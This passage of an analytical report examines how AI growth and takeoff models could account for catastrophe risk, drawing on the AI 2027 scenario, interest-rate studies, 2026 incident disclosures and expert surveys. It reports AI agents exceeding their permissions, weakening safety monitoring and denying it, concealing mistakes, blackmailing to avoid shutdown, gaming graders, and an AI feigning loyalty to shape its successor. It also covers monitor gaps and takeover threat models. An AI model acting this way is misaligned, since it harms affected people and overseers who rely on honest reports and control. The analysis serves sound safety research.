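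The group had paid a consultant to criticise drafts, and the consultant published the remaining objections when the scenario came out. The consultant called it an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation, and argued that this makes the group's views hard to work out. For example, the group might have people hand over control in 2040 because it thinks that date is best, or because it thinks nothing slower is politically possible. The consultant would prefer a much slower handover, and had advised the group to remove every date after the treaty because the pace should depend on alignment research and what voters want.

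The consultant also thought the story exaggerates the race between America and China. Political conflict at home might make both governments cautious about AI, and telling them they are bound to race could help cause one. Finally, the consultant objected that the group accepts a sudden takeoff too readily, since AI's effects on the world had so far been much smaller than people would expect from its test scores.

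Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the criticisms but strongly rejected the last one, that he had ignored the evidence. He pointed to his record of forecasts since 2021 and said that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the 2027 story predicted. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is already a real-world effect, and probably the most important kind. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't help a reader tell which parts of AI 2040 the group wants and which it merely thinks achievable. Another commenter pointed out that the appendices discuss how plausible and desirable the policies are, though that helps only people who read them.

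### What a written branch adds

The best argument for writing branches by hand is that a story has to explain how a failure happens. This helps readers decide what to guard against, which an equation with a 2% hazard rate doesn't do. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland explained on AXRP that an escaped AI would have access to few chips, so the AI systems still inside the leading companies would soon overtake it. If Agent-4 stays and appears loyal, it can design its own successor and eventually advise the government. Someone who finds this convincing would worry less about AI breaking out of a data centre and more about who checks its research on the next system.

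Writing out the mechanism also shows what it depends on. The story has one company well ahead of its American rivals because that seemed to be the situation when the team began writing. By the time it published, the team thought a closer race was more likely. Lifland believes several equally advanced companies could use their AI systems to watch for rogue ones, and that it would be harder for any one company to dominate. But the companies would trust each other less and might race harder.

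People can check some of these conditions as AI develops. For example, AI 2027 says its story would be considerably more optimistic if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, because misalignment would be much easier to notice. A developer can find out whether its AI systems reason that way, but the growth models have no variable for it.

A story can suggest policies too. In one of his shorter sketches from 2023, Alexander imagines a government or company rewarding any AI system that admits to being misaligned. In a world where no AI can take over alone, a system might prefer a guaranteed reward to a risky plot, and researchers could then study what had gone wrong in its training. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would break their promise, which would give AI systems a reason not to come forward. He thought somebody should set up a way to guarantee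 such deals in advance.

The team tested its ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. This helps catch steps that make no sense, such as a government ignoring something it would obviously notice. It is weaker evidence about how likely the whole story is, because people with similar assumptions could find the same unlikely plot convincing.

Detail makes any story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has an 11% chance. Lifland and his coauthors accept this, and say they aren't attached to the particular path they chose. But leaving out everything unlikely would be misleading. Suppose, as Lifland does, that an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include one,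 even though the chance of at least one in five years is about 84%.

### What readers may take from the numbers

Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the forecasts published with the story turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". That is fair for computing power and, with some reservations, for the dates. But a reader impressed by the simulations may also trust the rest of the story because of them, although no simulation produced the misalignment, the vote or the biological weapons.

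The pseudonymous critic titotal made a related complaint in 2025 about people treating rough models as rigorous research and attaching them to a story. The roughness matters in the accelerating version of the timelines model. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The time horizon would become infinite by the end of 2028 even if it had started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Lifland told AXRP that he had set the 10% crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable.

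He accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but rejected nearly all of the arguments against doing this kind of work. He thinks forecasters must rely on intuition until they find a trend that more people agree how to extend. Lifland and Jurkovic also added a warning that their forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgment, and disclosed a programming error that had made the superhuman coder arrive about nine months too early in one of their models.

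The group's next model moved the date much further, predicting full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The group has since moved its forecasts to earlier dates. None of these changes gave anyone a reason to think Agent-4 was more or less likely to be misaligned. By the same reasoning, titotal's criticisms weaken the case for 2027 but not the case for a takeover, and a perfect timelines model wouldn't have strengthened the case for a takeover.

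A different problem with having two endings is that readers may assume they are about equally likely. The plot encourages this because the committee splits 6–4 in both endings, and two people changing their minds is enough to decide humanity's future. A single ending could look like a confident prediction, which the team wanted to avoid. But the team could have printed each author's probability beside each ending, even though the authors disagreed.

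But labels don't always prevent misreadings. On the website for the later model, the AI Futures Project at first showed results based on Lifland's settings, with his name next to the graphs, and journalists still reported them as Kokotajlo's. Many readers also took the year in the story's title as an exact prediction, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

Lifland has considered replacing some of the writers' judgment with a simulation of alignment. At each step, the program would draw the AI's goals at random, work out whether tests reveal a problem, and model how the company responds. He has also tried a very simple version, in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power goes to alignment work and how well the company's leaders make decisions. But he doubts that a larger simulation would be much use until there is a good way to estimate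 the chance that an AI is misaligned at each step and how much each precaution changes that chance.

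## Can the risk be added after the model has run?

Someone who already has an estimate of the chance of catastrophe may not need a larger simulation. They could run an ordinary growth model and multiply its results by the chance of survival. If the model predicts consumption will be 50 times today's level in 30 years, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving that long, expected consumption is 45 times today's level, counting extinction as zero.

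Adding the risk afterwards works if catastrophe is independent of everything in the model. The danger must be the same on every path the model can produce, and people must not change their behaviour because of it. An asteroid that no astronomer has noticed would meet both conditions. If the danger varies between paths, the modeller needs a separate multiplier for each one. If people react to the danger, the paths are wrong, and a multiplier won't correct them.

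### When some paths are more dangerous

Suppose a takeoff model produces three equally likely runs, with takeoffs of 1, 3 and 10 years, and humanity is more likely to survive the slower ones. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Length of takeoff | Probability in the model | Chance of survival | Probability given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| 3 years | 33% | 80% | 36% |
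| 10 years | 33% | 95% | 42% |

The last column divides each run's chance of survival by the sum of all three. Takeoff in the model lasts 4.7 years on average, and 5.5 years in the worlds where people survive. A pension fund should plan with 5.5 years, because it only has to pay out if its members are alive. A government preparing for takeoff should use 4.7, because it can't assume that it will survive.

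Using one multiplier for all three runs also exaggerates the benefits. If the fastest run makes people 20 times richer, the middle one 10 times and the slowest 4 times, multiplying the average gain by the average chance of survival gives 8.5. Multiplying each gain by its own chance of survival and then averaging gives 7.3, because the run that makes people richest is also the most dangerous.

A modeller can make this correction without changing the model, but needs a probability of survival for each run. The earlier calculation linking takeoff length to alignment failure shows how uncertain those probabilities are. The average takeoff among surviving worlds rises from 4.7 years to 6.7 if AI doesn't help with alignment research at all. It stays at 4.7 if AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research, because all three runs are then equally dangerous.

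### When people respond to the danger

People who expect a disaster may save less, invest less or demand stricter laws long before it happens. A planner like GATE's, with a discount rate of 3% a year, values a benefit ten years away at 74% of an immediate one. If the planner learns of an extinction risk of 5% a year, that value falls to 45%. The planner would then probably build fewer data centres, so automation would come later even if the disaster never happened. A user who imitates this effect by raising the discount rate has to raise it before running the model.

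Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for this kind of response in real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. In the simplest version of their argument, with no uncertainty about growth,

real interest rate = discount rate + hazard rate + relative risk aversion × growth of consumption

People who expect to become very rich or to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. With a discount rate of 1% and a relative risk aversion of 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. An extinction risk of 28% a year would also raise it to 31%, even if growth stayed at 2%.

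In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would be misaligned and kill everyone, and growth of 30% a year otherwise. In their model, the real interest rate on a 30-year loan is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. Increasing the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates might therefore show that investors expect transformative AI, but they would be of little use for telling whether investors expect it to bring rapid growth or extinction.

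The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or they were badly wrong. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still far too low for a market that expected explosive growth.

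Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. According to Chow and colleagues, families in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these are risks to individuals, and the forum post reports almost no evidence on how interest rates respond to a risk of extinction.

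A disaster that people expect to survive could instead raise investment, because they might save more to protect themselves. The "chance of catastrophe" that a modeller multiplies by may therefore combine dangers that raise investment with dangers that lower it.

Faster growth may not raise interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that AI could make goods much better, not just more plentiful. If a dollar could buy a cure for ageing in 2050, people might save more now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and add that rates also might not rise if growth is very uncertain or if people mainly want to be richer than their neighbours. An extinction risk would still raise rates in these cases.

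Other economists expect people to save more because AI could affect their wages. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth because richer ones will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. One-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, because nobody wants to lend without a high return. According to the business newsletter Blockworks, a later paper by Maresca finds instead that the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, because people who depend on wages and can't buy risky assets rush to save.

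The evidence hardest to reconcile with Chow and colleagues' argument comes from the bond market. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term interest rates on American government debt fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

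In a simple model, a typical release would have had to lower either investors' forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that progress in AI would do either. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, 2026) suggests instead that people who lend to the American government are in effect betting on productivity growth. If AI makes the economy grow, the government can repay its debts more easily, so lenders accept a lower rate.

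"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate an economy settles at after temporary shocks pass. Many estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But the four estimates tracked in the paper fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so news about AI doesn't seem to explain the rise.

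These economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates, but in all their models people act on what they expect. That breaks the second condition for independence. How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond, and so far interest rates show little sign that fear of extinction is changing how much people save. But interest rates reflect investors' beliefs, which could be wrong, so they are weak evidence about the danger itself.

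Governments and companies may respond more strongly than savers. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson mentions that people may become more worried once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and deliberately slow down. Suppose a model predicts a three-year takeoff with a 20% risk of disaster, and governments respond by stretching it to six years, which halves the risk. Multiplying the results of the three-year run by 80% would then be wrong, because the takeoff would last six years and the risk would be 10%.

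AI systems might respond to the danger too. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), companies give computing power to AI agents that pursue both profit and a score their owners don't value, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As the agents divert more computing power to raising this score, a disaster that destroys part of every company's output becomes more likely. The disaster would reduce profits but not the score, so a higher risk makes pursuing profit less attractive and the agents divert more. The same economy can therefore settle into either a safe state with little diversion or a dangerous one with a lot.

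Wages work in the other direction. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer employees, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. To find out which force is stronger, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers gave a single outcome, with fairly little diversion and almost no extra diversion caused by the shared risk. AI models' opinions about how AI behaves are weak evidence, but at those values adding the risk afterwards would do little harm.

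### When misaligned AI spreads differently

Davidson tentatively estimates that AI will take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, but this applies only if the AI is aligned. Misaligned AI systems could override people's decisions by force once they realise they can take over, and AI's impact could then jump.

His simulation produces neither of these paths, because it has no takeover and, the *Takeoff speeds report* warns, the simulation's figures for economic impact don't account for various possible delays. Averaging the two paths wouldn't give a useful forecast either. If people put aligned AI to work at a steady pace, it does 50% of tasks after four years and about 58% after five. If misaligned AI spreads at the same pace but takes over after four years, it might do everything by the fifth. If the two cases are equally likely, the average for the fifth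 year is 79%, which happens in neither case.

Davidson isn't confident about the slow path, because companies might keep their best AI for their own research and then release superhuman systems all at once. Those systems could be aligned and still spread quickly, for example by honestly persuading regulators to allow them, so a sudden jump in AI use would not prove that anyone had lost control.

A takeover might not cause a jump in output, either. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay the same. AI systems could take control of the world in a week and still need years to build factories, so economic statistics might at first show only a boom.

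### When people don't get the output

GDP counts what an economy produces, regardless of who receives it. It has been a reasonable guide to living standards partly because people do most of the work and most of the buying. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. People could then lose their influence over what the economy produces, even without an AI takeover.

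Growiec and Prettner describe a takeover in which AI controls all output and leaves people nothing to live on. The table shows a slower version, in which AI does all the work in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Each year AI keeps a larger share of output to build more machines, and people consume the rest.

| Year | Output | Share that AI keeps | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
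| 3 | 220 | 30% | 154 |
| 6 | 483 | 60% | 193 |
| 9 | 1,060 | 90% | 106 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 100% | 0 |

People get richer for six years, even as AI's share of output rises above half. By the ninth year they are almost back where they started, and in the tenth they have nothing, while output is nearly 14 times its original level. GDP grows by 30% every year, so its growth doesn't reveal the loss. Multiplying GDP by the chance of survival doesn't capture the loss in the years in between either, because everyone is still alive but people get only part of the output.

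In Pinter's model, output falls when AI agents take resources for themselves, because the computing power they divert produces nothing for the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a threshold of alignment below which each additional AI agent takes more resources than it returns in useful work. An owner might notice this loss. In the table, by contrast, AI makes the economy more productive, and people lose only because they don't own the result.

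Whether this counts as a catastrophe also depends on whose consumption matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that someone who considers AI humanity's successor could see a shift of consumption from people to AI agents as an improvement. GATE excludes that view. But its household receives everything AI produces, so its consumption figures would be as misleading as GDP in the tenth year.

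### What a modeller can still separate

Adding the risk afterwards probably works best for forecasts of computing power and investment over the next few years. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving three years but only a 74% chance of surviving 30, so ignoring the risk causes a much smaller error in a short forecast. Investors also don't seem to be holding back out of fear of extinction. A frightening accident or a new law could quickly reduce investment, and earlier forecasts would then be too high.

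Models can still show how one part of the economy affects another, for instance how much a shortage of human checkers slows growth when AI does everything else. The size of that slowdown depends on how tasks fit together, and the result holds as long as AI does the work people give it. Forecasts of takeoff length need more care, because the modeler has to give each run its own chance of survival.

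Adding the risk after the model has run can't correct predictions of consumption, welfare or interest rates decades from now, because these depend on how people respond to the danger and on who receives the output. It doesn't work for comparing policies either, unless someone estimates the risk separately for each policy. Multiplying every result by the same chance of survival leaves the policies in the same order, even if the top-ranked one is by far the most dangerous.

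## Can observed AI behaviour supply a failure rate?

A modeller who wants to give each run its own chance of survival needs a source for those numbers. One could try to derive a failure rate from the many cases AI companies published in 2026 of their systems doing things that nobody had authorised.

Growth models are missing two different numbers, though. A routine failure wastes work or does repairable damage, so it enters a model as lost productivity. A catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent takeover, enters as a hazard rate because nobody can repair it. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence about routine failures than about catastrophe.

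### The incidents of 2026

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In June an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. That same month, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it, after questioning in its written reasoning whether it had permission.

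Other cases involve dishonesty. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes models that invented data or left notes advising their future selves to conceal mistakes. On 27 occasions, one model in training wrote itself notes about disregarding its usual constraints.

According to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are especially awkward for a modeller because companies rely on monitoring to find such incidents.

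Anthropic found four incidents in which versions of its AI, Claude, broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless about the harm they might do. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

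### From incidents to a rate

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, so it depends heavily on which occasions count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one version of Claude took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The table compares those tests with Anthropic's searches of its own records.

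| Runs counted | Runs with a serious incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK cybersecurity tests of one model | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All records in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest, and none of them is a rate for ordinary use. In every run of the UK tests, the AI had a hacking task and an open internet connection, with the usual safeguards off. In most of the 481 million records, the AI probably had no chance to attack anyone, since a first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

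The rate also changes from one model to the next. When Anthropic simulated part of its worst incident, the model responsible did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A modeller could extrapolate that decline, but Anthropic is unsure how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

Published incidents are also a poor sample. OpenAI decides which cases to disclose, and it finds them after a delay, so any count for recent months is probably too low. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 13 incidents from Anthropic's report on one model and only one from its report on another. That gap may reflect how much Anthropic wrote about each model as much as how the models behaved. AINews reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the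 1,000 came from deliberate tests, so even if we knew the total number of conversations, we couldn't use them to calculate a failure rate for normal work.

A company could measure its own routine failure rate much better by choosing tasks at random and having people check them. If checkers found 200 failures in 10,000 tasks, the rate would be 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. If finding and repairing each failure took as much AI work as ten ordinary tasks, the company would lose 22% of its AI's output, 2% from the failed tasks and 20% from finding and repairing them. In a takeoff model this works like an alignment tax of 22%. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a one-time loss of that size delays progress by less than six weeks. Even a fairly high rate of routine failure would therefore make little difference to most growth forecasts.

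### Whether training makes AI reliable

In 2025, Anthropic found that AI systems from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of Claude. They tested it in scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the new training, it did so 22% of the time.

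They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training. They then tried examples in which a person with an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. These looked quite different from the test but worked about as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

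The most important result for modellers compares two released versions of Claude. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on situations like those in the blackmail test, and both had blackmail rates at or near zero. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. A modeller who used the blackmail test to set a failure rate would have given both systems the same number.

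Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods won't stop an AI from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and that Anthropic's tests can't rule out catastrophic action by Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI systems, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that depend on written reasoning could therefore miss more failures, and the measured failure rate might fall even if behaviour got worse.

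### Why small failures don't measure catastrophe

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day and the rest can cover for them. If the agents share a flaw that affects them all on the same days, all 1,000 fail together on 1% of days and none fail on the others. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. Shared flaws are a realistic worry because many AI agents are copies of a single system.

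The oil company BP made a similar mistake before a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly counted accidents like slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a refinery explodes.

A long record without a catastrophe isn't much help either. If something has never happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's 481 million records contain no catastrophe, which gives a limit of about six per billion. At a billion tasks a year, that limit would still allow about six catastrophes annually.

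More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because an AI too weak to take over will have no takeovers on its record, whatever its goals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Incidents can inform part of an estimate. For an AI to cause a catastrophe, it has to attempt something forbidden, people have to fail to stop it, and the result has to be beyond repair. Tests give some evidence about the first two steps. For example, Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed one of the three incidents it studied in depth, because the AI's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. No incident so far gives a probability for the third step. If that probability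 could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, even if researchers measure the other two probabilities exactly.

### Broken assumption or normal engineering?

The incidents do refute the literal assumption in the growth models that AI always does what its owners want. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's earlier decision to pause internal use of a model and build new safeguards. But he thinks a model that gets around its instructions whenever this helps it finish a task is fundamentally misaligned, even if such incidents become rarer.

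Training may even encourage such misbehaviour. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders failed to detect. In one of the published cases, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI that graded its answers marked some of them correct. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said that alignment and monitoring weren't good enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

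The incidents can also be read as evidence that engineers find and fix faults, as Barnett and colleagues expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a test that the agents hadn't trained on. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

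This is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they know how to measure it. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave it no warning of its most serious incidents, and new faults keep appearing. After Anthropic had made substantial progress on blackmail, a follow-up on its alignment blog described AI agents in simulated workplaces altering records and hiding changes to code. Engineers can keep fixing faults after they appear as long as each failure leaves someone able to fix it, but an AI takeover might leave no one able to do so.

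### What experts estimate

Without a measured hazard rate, modellers have to rely on opinion. The survey Jones cites, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, and the answers evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded. Opinions also varied widely. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

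In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, in a tournament whose 169 participants spent months exchanging arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

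In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, but weeks of further debate didn't close the gap. Their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. The superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities. They gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' estimates of danger less weight, though it doesn't prove them wrong about extinction.

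Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't. The growth models are in effect built on the first view.

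The choice of experts can determine a model's result. The table uses the corrected version of Jones's safety-spending model, which counts all ten years of cost. It treats each estimate as if all the danger fell within those ten years, which overstates the recommended spending.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Best share of GDP for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0% |
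| AI specialists in the tournament | 3% | 2.6% |
| AI researchers, any cause | 5% | 8.3% |
| AI researchers, loss of control | 10% | 15.8% |

For the United States, the gap between the first two rows is about $800 billion a year. A modeller can't easily settle it by averaging the two tournament estimates. The average is 1.7%, and the model's recommended spending is zero when the risk is below about 2.4%, so the average gives the same result as the superforecasters' estimate, which is no spending.

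## Does advice to invest more or go faster survive the risk?

Experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, but a modeller can still calculate how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of faster AI. Some economists have based investment advice on models that contain no catastrophe, and this calculation shows how easily a small risk could reverse that advice.

### The $25 trillion recommendation

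The clearest advice to invest more or go faster comes from the GATE model. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho wrote that the best level of AI investment for that year in the model's simulations was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. They took this as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

The argument for investing more starts from wages. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do every job could capture much of that value. If spending $25 trillion now brought full automation one year closer, and a year of full automation were worth $50 trillion, the spending would return twice its cost. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project is only 2% of what GATE's planner would spend in the first year.

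Potlogea and Ho asked why real investors spend so much less. They first turned on the research wedge, which weakens the effect of research spending, but this barely changed the initial share of world output invested. They then added investors who see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut the initial share from 24% to about 15%, still roughly $16 trillion. Investors might also fear future taxes and regulation, or doubt that robots will be cheap. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

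Both tests concern how much investors can expect to earn. They don't include any harm, and most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the investors. Potlogea and Ho say that the case for more investment has to be weighed against AI's negative externalities, but they don't attempt this.

Epoch AI had treated a similar result more cautiously three months earlier. Its announcement, *GATE*, cited the model's immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year in AI as an example of an unrealistic prediction. One reason is that AI in the model can replace people at every task without needing robots or other equipment.

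Actual investment has grown quickly since then. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year, which is about 3% of GATE's figure for 2025 and less than 1% of world output. That total excludes all other companies, but includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. By July, the technology giants had spent over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, according to Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. GATE's planner would spend that much in about two weeks.

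### How much risk cancels a year's gain

Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units before full automation and 8 after it, and people have 40 years left to live. The 6 is Jones's value for a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. In his logarithmic formula, consumption has to rise about sevenfold for the value to reach 8.

If full automation arrives a year early, each person gets one year at 8 instead of 6, a gain of 2 units. Extinction would cost each person 40 years at 8, or 320 units. The added risk that cancels the gain is therefore

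2 / 320 = 0.6%

Going a year faster is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of extinction by less than about 0.6 percentage points. For going ten years faster, the limit is about 6 points. At a relative risk aversion of 2, welfare in Jones's formula never rises above 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify less than 0.4 percentage points of extra risk for each year.

The limit falls sharply if future generations count. Extinction would cost them their entire lives, but they gain almost nothing from automation arriving a year early, because they will be born after it either way. If ten future generations of the same size count equally, each with 80 years of life at 8 units a year, the loss from extinction rises from 320 units to 6,720, and the limit falls to 0.03 points.

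Counting people who would otherwise die soon raises the limit on acceptable risk. Someone with one year left can expect 6 units. If advanced AI would give them 40 years at 8 units a year, they gain on average at any risk below 98%. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If full automation would give each of these people 40 more years, the average gain from automating a year earlier rises from 2 units to 4.4, and the limit rises to 1.4 percentage points.

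GATE doesn't model how investment affects danger, so it can't show whether the risk added by an extra $25 trillion would stay below any of these limits. That effect also depends on what the money pays for. Jones thinks society should spend far more on safety research, which could lower the risk, so advice to invest more isn't always advice to go faster.

### The case for going faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much attention to the danger of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes perhaps the strongest case that building superintelligence soon could be right even if it is very dangerous. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing, so delay could also lead to deaths.

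Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of extinction was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

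He then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. In his model, the best time to launch is when the chance of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

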